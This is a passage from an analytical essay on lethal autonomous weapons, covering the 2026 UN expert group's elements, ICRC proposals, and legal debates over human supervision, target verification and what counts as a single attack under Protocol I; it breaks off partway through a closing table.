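The directive does not fix how much human judgment is "appropriate". American officials have explained that human judgment can mean involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control of it. This flexibility has the same rationale as Amoroso and Tamburrini's sliding scale, which is that a ship's missile defence and a drone over a village should not have the same rules. But the department decides what is appropriate, and close supervision is not the default. A reviewer could approve or reject the six-drone console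 without breaking the directive.

The Pentagon appears not to have replaced the directive since 25 January 2023. Sari still cited that version in 2026, though this is weak evidence that the directive has not changed since.

### What the UN experts agreed

International talks on such standards have taken place mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons spent 2024 to 2026 drafting "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group adopted them by consensus on Friday 4 September 2026, after its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked delegates that evening to continue past the session's scheduled end. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) gave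 the number of countries as 128 and the date of the agreement as Saturday.

Paragraph 25 describes the weapons in question. According to an automatic and unofficial United Nations transcript, the chair recorded shortly before adoption that the group understood the paragraph to cover any system that "is capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging targets without human intervention, whatever its designers intended. On that reading, it covers a drone that can fire by itself, even while a supervisor with a veto is watching.

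The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. If an officer identifies one convoy and a missile chooses among its trucks, the missile may therefore fall outside the description. If the officer specifies only "hostile pickups" and the software decides which trucks those are, the weapon falls within it. This is a useful clarification. Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines*, written while the group was still drafting, complained that delegates had argued for two years about the word "identify" and paid little attention to what it means to select a target.

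The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed ways to provide it. Many of these measures were still in the draft on which Bonnie Docherty commented on 1 September 2026 (Human Rights Watch, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026). Two days later the chair presented a revised draft (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). After the adoption he summarised the result at a preparatory meeting (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

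| Matter | Draft of 18 December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of command | A person assesses legal obligations within a responsible chain of command | In the draft of 1 September; Armenia welcomed its retention on 3 September |
| Scale, duration and area | Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | In the draft of 1 September |
| Changes to the mission | No significant change by the system without human intervention | In the draft of 1 September; Turkey commented on a clause about mission parameters just before adoption |
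| Deactivation | Timely deactivation "and/or" self-destruction or a similar mechanism | In the draft of 1 September |
| Understanding of the weapon | States ensure that its capabilities, limitations and effects "are understood" | States ensure that its use and effects "can be understood" (chair's summary of the adopted text) |
| Interfaces | States should provide "understandable human-machine interfaces" | Absent from the chair's summary |
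| Automation bias | States should prevent and mitigate it "as much as possible" | Measures against bias in the draft of 1 September; the chair's summary does not name automation bias |

The September drafts are an imperfect guide to the adopted wording. Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had disappeared. But the chair's summary confirms that the adopted text requires control and human judgment, specifies how people exercise them, and contains measures on risk and accountability.

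The change from "are understood" to "can be understood" matters most for supervisors. When the chair introduced it on 3 September, he reasoned that it is easier to ensure that people can understand something than that they do. That is a fair drafting point, but a weapon with an excellent manual "can be understood" by a supervisor who has never opened it. The safety of the two men in the truck depends on whether the supervisor does understand the weapon.

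A smaller change concerns the word "human". In December it applied to both judgement and control, and Human Rights Watch urged the group to keep it that way. The chair's summary reads "control and human judgment". If the transcript is accurate, a state could try to argue that software may exercise some of the control, as long as human judgment is involved at some point.

Other language in the draft became more demanding during 2026. By July it required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, which the December text did not. Some delegations objected to terms that have no agreed meaning in humanitarian law. The chair seems to have had these terms in mind when he said on 3 September that he was keeping a disputed paragraph and clarifying what its concepts required.

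The terms "situational awareness" and "workload" do not appear in the December draft or in the chair's summary of the adopted elements, though a summary might omit a sub-paragraph. The draft's closest requirement is that the people responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, which would call for something like Endsley's projection. The draft limits how many attacks a weapon may carry out autonomously, but it does not limit how many weapons one person may supervise or set a minimum time for assessing a target. The clause on deactivation allows self-destruction as an alternative, so a weapon with a timer and no supervisor could satisfy it.

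The text's wording is general enough that a determined government could interpret it as covering what supervisors need. It could argue that nobody "controls" the effects of six drones at once, and that a ten-second countdown is incompatible with a human assessment of the law. Another government could accept the same wording and leave the console unchanged. Russia told the preparatory meeting that states should decide for themselves on the forms and methods of control, and Turkey said for the record that the text should not require constant direct control.

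The elements are not legally binding, and France reminded colleagues on 3 September that the text was not a treaty. Even in the December draft, states only "should" take the measures on testing, training and automation bias. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the group in March, asked for these measures to become obligations.

### Why the Red Cross wants fewer permitted targets

The ICRC supported the draft elements as a basis for negotiation but thought they left out the most important limits. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed two additions. States would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. They would restrict all other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military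 radars.

These controls on the weapon remove the judgments that supervisors find hardest. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of unlawfully harming civilians or soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. The ban would spare supervisors from having to recognise a surrender, perhaps from a single gesture in poor video, before the weapon fired. The ICRC also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would get hold of such weapons once armies had developed them.

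The ICRC argues that an object's status can change over time, and gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. An attacker who relies on the earlier information may strike the bus after it has become a protected object again. Information about a tank is less likely to go out of date. The pickup is like the bus, and under this rule no autonomous weapon could attack it even when it had rockets in the back.

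The ICRC's claim of a "significantly lower risk" is appropriately measured. A supervisor whose drones attack only tanks no longer has to tell fighters from farm workers in trucks, but still has to check the tank's surroundings and crew. The tank may be parked beside a school, or its crew may be surrendering. Proportionality and the duty to call off an attack apply to attacks on tanks too. Limiting targets in this way would help most with comprehension, the second of Endsley's levels, and rather less with perception and projection.

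Armies would lose opportunities to attack under this limit. Many of their targets, such as supply trucks and commandeered farmhouses, are military only by use or location. Armies could still attack these targets, but a person would have to choose each one.

According to the ICRC, the GGE on LAWS removed a restriction in earlier drafts that limited targets to military objectives by nature. The ICRC cites the December text as one example, but that text limits targets only to "military objects", a broader term that could include a truck full of rockets. By July the draft had dropped even that limit, moving away from the ICRC's position on targets.

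### What the Review Conference decided

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ran from 16 November 2026 until early on Saturday 21 November. Supporters of binding rules had wanted the adopted elements to lead directly to a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), issued with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol. The ICRC wanted states to negotiate one in 2027. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution that, according to the ICRC, called for negotiating an instrument.

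The conference refused a mandate to negotiate a legally binding treaty. It agreed to continue the work for two more years, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A group of governmental experts will develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, says most countries favoured a binding agreement and the United States and Russia opposed one. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop".

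Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and told reporters that a binding instrument was still possible, according to A News. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable, since the group had never had a mandate to produce an instrument before, but the new mandate does not oblige any state to accept the one it produces. Until at least late 2028, then, national policies and existing humanitarian law will govern how many drones a supervisor watches and how long the countdown runs, though the law sets neither number.

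## The cases for judgment before launch and for judging by results

The arguments so far concern what the supervisor watching the pickup would need, such as more time, fewer drones or an easier target. Two other positions do not rely on anyone watching the truck. The first is that the judgment required by the principle of distinction belongs to planning and command, before the drone takes off. The second is that an army should use whichever means of attack harms fewer civilians, and that soldiers are a weaker benchmark than the critics suppose.

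### A rule about attacks

Nathan Wood, who studies the ethics of war at the Hamburg University of Technology, thinks critics of autonomous weapons ask the wrong question when they ask whether the weapons can tell a civilian from a soldier. Rifles and grenades cannot do so either, but nobody concludes that every use of them is unlawful. Wood argues that the principle of distinction binds the people who attack, who can use the same weapon lawfully in one place and unlawfully in another. He accepts that Protocol I forbids attacks with a weapon that nobody can direct at a military objective, but he thinks lesser weaknesses only limit where and when commanders may use a weapon.

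Some anti-tank weapons, for example, search for tanks by sound or ground vibration and can mistake heavy farm machinery for them. A commander who knows this may send them over an empty plain but should think hard before using them on farmland at harvest time. Wood would not rule them out even there, because destroying the enemy's tanks might matter enough to justify the risk, and every other available weapon might be less discriminating.

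Wood admits that fighters without uniforms are a harder case. A lookout, a man directing mortar fire by phone and someone carrying supplies to a unit may all be taking a direct part in hostilities without doing anything that looks like fighting on camera. He says a cautious program would treat them as civilians until it had conclusive evidence. It would presumably spare the pickup, since two men sitting beside a long shape are not visibly fighting.

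To compare autonomous weapons with existing ones, Wood imagines an enemy command centre in a city. Five to ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries, usually work there, and the office building next door holds a few dozen people during working hours. He stipulates that the target is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. The attacker could drop a precision-guided bomb, which would kill everyone inside and might damage the offices, or send a small armed drone that recognises combat dress reliably and weapons less reliably. The drone would probably kill every soldier in the building. It would probably also kill three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol.

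Wood concludes that the duty to minimise civilian harm obliges the attacker to choose the drone over the bomb, because the drone will probably kill fewer of the same civilians. Anyone who would approve the bomb therefore has little reason to object to the drone.

One might reply that the two weapons kill civilians in different ways. The bomb kills a cleaner because she is inside a military target, whereas the drone picks her out and shoots her. Wood answers by asking who broke the law, and when. The drone cannot break the law because it is not an agent. The attacker sent it against the command centre with the same intention as someone dropping the bomb. In Wood's view, the attack is the human act of sending the drone, and everything after that is the execution of a process, like a shell following its trajectory.

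This is persuasive for the command centre, where a person has chosen the building, knows roughly who is inside and has a good idea of the drone's error rate. It is less persuasive for the farmland, where nobody chose the truck or knew it was coming, and the number of civilians on the road that afternoon is a guess. Wood himself warns that a weapon without limits on time and area could put large areas at grave risk, and he asks whether a weapon is predictable enough for the particular mission.

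His example also leaves out a third option, a drone with a supervisor who could watch its video and stop it from shooting a woman with a mop. If that were feasible, the duty to minimise harm would seem to require the supervisor as well as the drone.

### Command instead of control

If the important judgment comes before launch, commanders need a way to make it well. In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher Kate Devitt (2023) notes that some autonomous systems act too fast for people to follow, others do so little for so long that people stop paying attention, and swarms do too many things at once. She therefore asks whether people could authorise a machine's actions in advance.

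Her model is the advance care directive, a document in which patients say which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves. A commander would write an "advance control directive" setting out what a system may and may not do while nobody can intervene.

Most of the work comes before anyone signs. Commanders would use the system in trials, exercises and simulations until they were confident that it could identify legitimate targets. Engineers would slow a fast system down in simulation so that the commander could review each decision, and speed up a slow one, such as a craft on long undersea surveillance. They would run a swarm at full speed against many different risks and show the commander how the results varied. Devitt wants commanders to have situational awareness in advance, by imagining future scenes in enough detail to take responsibility for them. She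 adds that a commander given only part of the relevant information has not decided freely, and so cannot bear moral responsibility for the decision.

A directive for the farmland might forbid attacks on any vehicle without a mounted weapon, or on anything within three hundred metres of a house. It would spare the two men in the pickup whether they were farm workers or a rocket team hiding its weapons under a tarpaulin, and the commander would have to accept that when signing it.

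Devitt acknowledges the weakness of her model. She writes that plenty of evidence shows medical directives often have no connection with the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and few conversations go deep enough to cover what eventually happens. War is no easier to foresee, and she quotes the Prussian general Moltke's warning that no plan extends with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. She answers that, unlike a patient, a machine can be restricted by its designers to a few functions that people can plan for, and it will not change its mind about the agreement.

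That helps with the machine's behaviour, but not with what happens on the road. The analogy also has an ethical gap, because patients consent to risks to their own bodies, while a commander accepts risks to the people in the truck. Devitt answers a related worry by saying that commanders also face risks, including legal blame and lasting guilt. Those risks may well make commanders careful, but they do not give the people in the truck any say.

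Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, reach a similar position from military doctrine. They object that meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They would build on mission command, which goes back to the Prussian army and which NATO has adopted as its general philosophy. Under mission command, leaders say what they want to achieve and how much risk they will accept, and trusted subordinates decide how to do it.

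A good lieutenant who is told to stop rockets from reaching the front knows that this does not include shooting farmers. Suchman doubted that machines could interpret an order this way, so mission command may require an ability that critics say software lacks. Hepworth and colleagues answer "Yes and No" when they ask whether machines can meet several of the principles of mission command. They also list monitoring the situation among the functions of mission command, so a commander who followed the doctrine would still be monitoring the drones.

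Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch legal scholar, has also questioned the focus on the last person in the chain, describing targeting as work spread over many people. Intelligence officers, planners, lawyers and commanders each settle part of the question, often long before a pilot takes off, and the pilot may release a bomb over coordinates without seeing what is there. Anyone who looks for human control only in the cockpit will miss most of it. Knowledge can also get lost when the work is divided this way. One officer may know that farmers are moving pipe this week, and an engineer may know that the software confuses pipes with rocket tubes. Unless someone combines these facts before launch, the drone will leave with a carefully considered plan that neither of them would have approved.

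### When the scene changes after launch

A plan can go out of date within a minute, which is presumably why Protocol I includes a duty to cancel an attack that proves unlawful.

Defenders of advance judgment reply that ordinary weapons have the same problem. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, points out that a cruise missile may fly for up to fifteen minutes, and civilians can enter or leave the area around the target in that time. Wood compares an autonomous weapon after launch to a guided missile following its programming, and few people think every long-range missile is unlawful.

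The reply is reasonable, but its strength depends on the delay between launch and strike. Someone who fires a cruise missile at a fuel depot has chosen the depot and can estimate who will be near it in fifteen minutes. The Harpy circles for nine hours, thirty-six times as long, and its operator has not chosen a particular radar. The comparison with existing weapons therefore supports attacks without a supervisor when the mission is short and the area is small and well known, but gives much less support to an afternoon's patrol over farmland.

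Wood also appeals to the Rendulic rule, from a trial of German generals after the Second World War. Under this rule, courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they acted. Wood infers that a fast-flying pilot has less of a duty to notice wounded soldiers than an infantryman looking into their trench. That seems fair to the pilot, but the army partly decides what information is available, as with the ten-second counter. Without the duty to choose careful means of attack, an army with poor cameras would owe civilians less than an army with good ones.

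Some governments want to keep the option of relying on advance authorisation. In September 2026, shortly before the UN experts adopted their elements, Turkey's delegate said that the references to control and human judgment should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use, according to the automatic United Nations transcript. She added that one paragraph did not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had authorised beforehand, including for self-protection and navigation. Turkey also denied that the text set any legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law.

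A state could accept all this and still require someone to check each target, because a person who checks once before firing is not involved constantly or at every phase. It could also cite the statement to justify a drone with a signed plan and no supervisor. The mention of self-protection should worry critics, since a drone might protect itself by shooting at whoever seems to be aiming at it.

### The soldier in the comparison

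People who hold the second position compare the machine with what would happen without it. Heller thinks critics compare autonomous weapons with an imaginary person who sees accurately, reasons well, controls fear and anger, and then acts on the decision. Like Sharkey, he draws on the psychology of fast and slow thinking, but he thinks people in combat will almost never have time to deliberate, so armies should stop relying on them at that moment.

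Much of his evidence concerns people seeing what they expect to see. In one experiment, American military cadets had to decide quickly whether a man was holding a gun or a tool. They mistook tools for guns more often after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing. In another, students holding a gun were more likely than students holding a ball to see guns in other people's hands.

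Two of Heller's examples are much closer to the work of a supervisor at a screen. Operators of the Patriot air defence system watched aircraft whose movements gave conflicting signs of friend or foe. Their errors depended on when the misleading sign appeared, and they relied on it more if it came early. Naval officers trained in air defence worked through six eighteen-minute simulated scenarios, using radar emissions, flight schedules, radio replies and changes of altitude to judge the threat. They ignored how common each kind of aircraft was and how reliable each source was, and they remembered more of the evidence that supported their conclusion. The experienced officers had the same biases as the trainees.

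Heller also describes how fatigue, load and stress affect people:

- Performance on a task involving decisions and short-term memory fell by 25% for each day without sleep.
- In a study of Norwegian cadets who had hardly slept, 59% were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants.
- After a demanding mental task lasting 49 minutes, soldiers were 16% more likely to shoot at a target by mistake, and Heller gives a figure of 33% from a later study with a different task.
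- Anxious police officers made almost twice as many wrong decisions about whether to shoot as calm ones, with errors approaching 20%, when suspects either had a gun or were surrendering.

He doubts that training can do much about this. The techniques that reduce bias mostly consist of slowing down and considering the opposite, which soldiers under fire cannot do. A US Army review he quotes reached the same conclusion.

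These findings refute the idealised picture of the soldier, but some apply less to supervisors than others. A person at a distant console is not hot, deafened or afraid of dying, and may have slept well. Heller says that nearly all the limits still apply to supervisors. The evidence supports him on expectation and mental load, which affected the Patriot operators and naval officers at their screens. The studies of exhausted cadets and frightened police are less relevant to the person watching the pickup.

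Heller proposes replacing control during an attack with "meaningful human certification", a phrase he takes from Mary Cummings. People would choose a lawful target or class of targets beforehand, and make sure that the weapon could carry out the mission at least as well as soldiers could. They would be rested and have time to argue and look things up, though he grants that they would still be subject to some bias. His position is close to Wood and Devitt's, but he adds a standard that the weapon must meet. Someone has to know how well soldiers and the weapon each perform the same mission before certifying the weapon.

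### Two scenes on the ground

Heller had worked on that comparison with Lena Trabucco, a political scientist and lawyer. Their paper *Beyond the Ban*, written in about 2022, proposes that researchers break each legal rule into the mental tasks it requires and measure how well machines and soldiers perform each task. Researchers would then estimate how far machines and soldiers could each improve, and work out which situations suit machines and which suit soldiers. The paper illustrates the first step with two scenes.

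In the first, an attacker sees a civilian truck loaded with building supplies in an area where enemy forces are operating. To avoid attacking it unlawfully, a soldier or a machine must recognise that it is a vehicle, that it is a truck rather than a tank, that it is civilian, and that it carries building supplies rather than ammunition.

The second scene happened in Afghanistan. Women were cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where American soldiers had been attacked before. The attacker must recognise ordinary clothing, see no military emblem, understand that the women are cutting grass and not digging a position, and tell sickles from rifles. The American soldiers failed to do this. They expected another attack, mistook the sickles for guns, and took the women for men because the women were using their headscarves to carry the grass instead of wearing them. The soldiers killed one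 of the group and wounded four others, all between six and seventeen years old.

Trabucco and Heller think a machine might eventually do better in both scenes. It would not be tired or frightened, and it could risk waiting, since nobody dies if the enemy destroys it. They also say it would not assume a vehicle was hostile merely because it expected to find the enemy. That last claim is too generous, because software trained mainly on pictures of hostile trucks can learn much the same expectation from its data. If every woman in its training pictures wore a headscarf, it could repeat the soldiers' mistake about the farmers.

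In the truck scene, better eyesight would help with the first three steps, but not with the fourth if a tarpaulin covered the load.

### Seeing and judging

Elliot Winter, a legal scholar, divides distinction into observation, recognition and judgment. In a 2020 article that Heller quotes, he argued that machines observe at least as well as people, faster and at higher resolution, and that their ability to recognise objects had reached human levels. But in a 2022 article that Trabucco and Heller quote, he wrote that machine judgment "still appears to be lagging behind that of humans". If he is right about all three, a drone could identify the sickle correctly and still fail to work out what someone was doing with it.

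Trabucco and Heller reply that applying the law takes less judgment than critics think. A soldier who raises a white flag has surrendered, whatever he is planning, and software can learn to recognise a flag. Where a case does need judgment, an army can limit the weapon to unambiguous targets. They add that soldiers may not judge any better than machines, and that machines will improve while human limits remain.

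Heller concedes that a person would sometimes understand a situation better than an autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch had imagined a mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. Heller agrees that a person has the advantage here if the guns look real and the mother shouts nothing that explains the game. But he thinks a soldier who had been awake for thirty-six hours and had just seen a friend die would very likely make a fatal mistake. Heller again leaves out the rested supervisor at a console, who might recognise the game if the video were clear enough and there were time.

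The evidence for machine recognition should also be treated with caution. Heller cites software that sorted photographs of consumer goods, including clothes, with about 95% accuracy. Heller and Trabucco both rely on a security system that detected weapons with nearly 95% accuracy as people walked through a doorway. Detection is harder in a field in poor light, as the trials of person detectors from the air showed.

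Even a weapon that really is 95% accurate can kill many civilians. Suppose it scans 2,000 people, of whom 20 are armed, and is right 95% of the time about both the armed and the unarmed. It will correctly flag 19 of the 20 armed people, but also 5% of the 1,980 others, which is 99 people. Of the 118 people flagged, 84% are unarmed. If 1,000 of the 2,000 were armed, only 5% of those flagged would be unarmed. A detector that is fairly useful against an infantry company would therefore be terrible in a market. Heller warns that soldiers judging a single case forget to consider how common the thing is overall, and an officer certifying this detector could easily make the same mistake.

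### Counting the civilians

Soldiers' errors do not show that machines make fewer. Trabucco and Heller accept this, and say that the question is an empirical one that nobody had studied systematically. They think machines may eventually do better in some situations. In a later article, Heller goes further and says it is only a matter of time before autonomous weapons comply with the law better than soldiers ever have. His additional evidence is mostly about human failings, so it does little to justify his greater confidence in machines.

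Useful field data would be hard to collect. Researchers would need to compare similar missions, because if an army sends its machines against tanks in open country and its soldiers into towns, the machines will harm fewer civilians. They would also have to establish who the dead were, which often takes an investigation on the ground. And they should compare soldiers alone, the machine alone, and the machine with a supervisor. Heller argues that supervisors add little because they trust the machine too much or too little, but this comparison could show that supervisors still catch some of its errors.

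Under the Rendulic rule, results alone cannot settle whether a particular attack was lawful. But results do matter to the choice of weapon. Heller thinks that if good data showed that a certain drone killed half as many civilians as infantry did on the same task, Protocol I would oblige an army that had the drone to use it. People who believe that a machine should never take a human life would still object. Heller says one cannot rebut this objection, only accept or reject its premises.

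A lower error rate per attack might not mean fewer deaths. If soldiers make 100 attacks and wrongly kill a civilian in 10% of them, 10 civilians die. If drones make attacks so cheap that the army launches 400, and 4% of them wrongly kill a civilian, 16 civilians die. Heller sees a similar problem with whole wars. He thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that fewer military casualties would make it easier for democracies to go to war, and he thinks fewer civilian casualties would have the same effect.

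## Whether someone must know about each target at the moment of attack

Even if good data showed that a certain drone kills fewer civilians than infantry would, the drone might still hit trucks whose occupants nobody had known anything about beforehand. Wood, Devitt and Heller think this can be lawful if people did the necessary thinking before launch. Sharkey and Human Rights Watch think someone has to assess the target when the weapon is about to strike. Much of the disagreement is about how to read a few lines of Protocol I.

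Governments also read the law differently. In May 2025, the chair of the UN expert group asked delegations whether humanitarian law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages a target. Varella (2025) summarised their answers in *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* for Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group. Germany said people would mostly exercise control before selection and engagement, and Australia said the law would not necessarily require control during them. France wanted control mainly through programming and limits on time, space and objectives, but it also wanted operators to be able to monitor the weapon's reliability. Mexico wanted people to be able to intervene when the situation on the ground changes. Human Rights Watch said people should exercise control "at the time of attack, not long before".

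Wood could accept that last phrase as written, because he thinks the attack is the launch. What each duty requires someone to know is therefore a separate question from when the attack takes place.

### What each duty requires someone to know

The duty to verify targets is the most demanding. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, divides it into four elements: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and singling out the particular person or object to attack (Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*). An army could largely complete the first three before the pickup appears. It could learn that the enemy moves rockets in white pickups, check its sources, and get legal advice that a pickup carrying rockets is a military objective. But it cannot single out a particular pickup until one is on the road. Sari concludes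 that the duty applies to the actual target, so an operator cannot fully meet it when activating the weapon.

According to Sari, the ICRC holds that the operator must fulfil the whole duty to verify targets before launch. This resembles Wood's position but has almost the opposite implication. If operators must verify everything in advance, and cannot verify a truck that has not appeared, they are not permitted to launch a weapon to hunt for trucks. That would fit the ICRC's (2026) proposal to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, since verifying a tank as a target mostly requires recognising that it is a tank.

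On Sari's reading, the duty continues after launch, but this does not by itself require a person to look at each target. He examines how operators and machines might divide the elements of the duty. Anyone who wants a human to check every target must therefore also assume that only people may make the legal assessment, a premise the ICRC accepts.

The presumption of civilian status in Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but the treaty does not say how much doubt is enough. In its 2003 judgment of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that an attacker may target a person only if it is reasonable to believe, given the attacker's circumstances and information, that the person is a combatant. The United Kingdom had declared a looser interpretation when it ratified the protocol in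 1998, under which the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the information, and does not override the commander's duty to protect their own troops.

Both versions assume that someone is thinking about a particular target. Software instead calculates a score, say 0.87 for "military vehicle", and fires if the score is above a threshold. Whoever set that threshold months earlier decided how much doubt the army would tolerate, perhaps without knowing how often a score of 0.87 turns out to be wrong. The officer who launches the weapon may know that one in twenty of the vehicles it attacks will be civilian without having doubts about any particular vehicle. If the presumption did not cover such knowledge, an army could avoid it by never considering targets individually. That would defeat the presumption's purpose, so the better view is that a known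 error rate counts as doubt, and that the officer has to address it before launch.

The duty to cancel begins when it "becomes apparent" that the target is unlawful. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol applies this duty mainly to the people carrying out the attack, but also to planners. Britain declared in 1998 that the duty binds only those with "the authority and practical possibility" to cancel or suspend. A supervisor with a stop button has the duty under either interpretation.

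Neither interpretation requires anyone to watch, though. If the drone's camera records a child beside the truck while the supervisor is looking at another screen, the child's presence has not become apparent to anyone. Under the duty to cancel alone, an army that watches its attacks less would have to cancel fewer of them. An obligation to watch has to come from the duty to verify or the duty of constant care.

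The duty of constant care applies "in the conduct of military operations", a wider term than attacks, so it covers the hour a drone spends circling even if, legally, the attack has not begun or has already ended. It requires a continuing effort to spare civilians more than it requires knowledge of each target. If villagers start coming home during that hour, someone on the staff should tell whoever can move or recall the drone. Lawyers disagree about whether a commander can breach this duty without also breaching one of the more specific duties in the same article, so it is a weak basis for requiring a supervisor.

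### How "feasible" and the reasonable commander limit these duties

Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, which is less than everything possible. The British declaration defines "feasible" as practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. On military considerations, Wood allows that the attacker in his command centre example might be permitted to use the bomb, despite the extra civilian deaths, if the army had an overriding need to keep the drone for another mission.

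Courts then ask what a reasonable commander would have done. The judges in the Galić case asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. This test protects commanders from being judged in hindsight, but it doesn't excuse a commander who ignored useful information, since that is not reasonable use.

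In the pickup case, the standard applies differently to the supervisor and the planner. A reasonable supervisor with ten seconds and five other videos to watch might well fail to notice an irrigation pipe, so the law would probably not blame this supervisor. A reasonable planner, with weeks to design the mission, could have foreseen that ten seconds would often be too short. If thirty seconds were practicable, the planner had a duty to allow them. Much of the question about the supervisor's duty is therefore about how the planner designed the mission.

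Feasibility also limits the critics' case. The law cannot require anyone to study a missile that will hit a ship in four seconds, but it can still require the crew to find out, before they switch the weapon on, whether airliners use the surrounding airspace.

### One attack or many

Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Wood relies on the word "acts" to treat sending the drone as the attack and its strikes as a process that follows. He adds that the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik makes similar points in *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024). On this reading, sending a drone that destroys five trucks in an hour is one attack, and the duties that govern the decision to attack apply once, before launch. On the rival reading, each strike is an attack with its own duties.

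Statements by states give Wood's reading some support. Britain declared that the military advantage of an attack means the advantage from the attack considered as a whole, not only from isolated parts of it. Armies also treat a raid with many bombs as one attack. But under Protocol I, a bombardment is indiscriminate if it treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town or village as a single objective. An officer who sends one weapon to attack every enemy truck in a town comes close to doing that.

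Landmines raise the same problem, since whoever lays a mine may be far away when it explodes. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary, the negotiators generally felt that there is an attack whenever a mine directly endangers a person. This suggests that an attack need not coincide with the human act of setting a weapon, though it doesn't show that each explosion is a separate attack.

A case from Serbia suggests that investigators may look at each release of a weapon separately. On 12 April 1999, a NATO airman was guiding a bomb by camera onto a railway bridge at Grdelica when a passenger train appeared, by NATO's account less than a second before impact. The crew then released a second bomb, which also hit the train. At least ten people died. Although both bombs were part of one mission against one bridge, a committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor considered separately what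 the crew knew before the second release. Its members disagreed about whether the second bomb had been reckless, but the committee recommended no investigation.

The UN experts faced a related problem when they described which weapons their text covers. Under a December 2025 draft from the CCW GGE on LAWS, a weapon could be covered even if a human operator had set its target parameters. Later drafts excluded weapons sent against a target, or specific group of targets, that people had chosen. At the final session, delegates debated the word order. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026), Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets" because a "specific group of targets" might let the weapon identify individual targets within a broader category. It wanted people to determine the specific targets. South Korea and Spain thought the extra "specific" added little.

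The chair kept his wording but put on record that a category from which the weapon picks its own targets is not a "specific group", as the United Nations transcript shows. He was explaining which weapons the text describes, so his statement does not settle what counts as one attack. But it does distinguish two situations that Wood treats as the same. An officer who has found an enemy column can verify it before launch, whereas an officer who specifies "heavy lorries" has not verified any of the vehicles on the road.

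A column can change after someone has verified it. Ireland's delegate warned that the operator's assessment of a target or group becomes less reliable the longer the weapon operates, and supported a Brazilian proposal to take time and circumstances into account. Sari writes that the law does not settle how long an assessment stays valid after activation, and cites a 2021 SIPRI report that treated this as an open question.

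Wood's reading, like his comparison with guided missiles, becomes weaker the longer the weapon searches and the more it selects for itself. Sari's argument avoids much of this difficulty because the treaty requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked". Even if an hour of strikes counts as one attack, the attacker must still verify each object in it as far as feasible.

### A bus on a road that was clear

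An officer wants to stop enemy lorries from bringing shells up a country road. At two o'clock, a reconnaissance crew finds no civilians on the road. The officer launches a loitering weapon, which will circle for up to an hour and dive on anything that matches its stored profile of a heavy lorry. At twenty past two, a bus taking people to market comes along the road, and its size and heat match the profile.

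The bus was travelling at 60 kilometres an hour, so it was 20 kilometres away when the crew made its check. The check was accurate, but the crew could not tell from it what would be on the road twenty minutes later. The army could have ruled out a bus at that speed for the full hour only by checking every approach for 60 kilometres or closing the road.

The readings place different requirements on the people involved. None of the sources in the table discusses this bus, so the entries apply the sources' reasoning to it.

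| Reading | Planner | Supervisor | Weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The launch is the attack (Wood) | Estimates the traffic for the next hour and shortens the flight, or chooses another weapon, if the risk is too high | Necessary only if supervision is a feasible way to reduce the harm | Stays within its limits and behaves as it did in tests |
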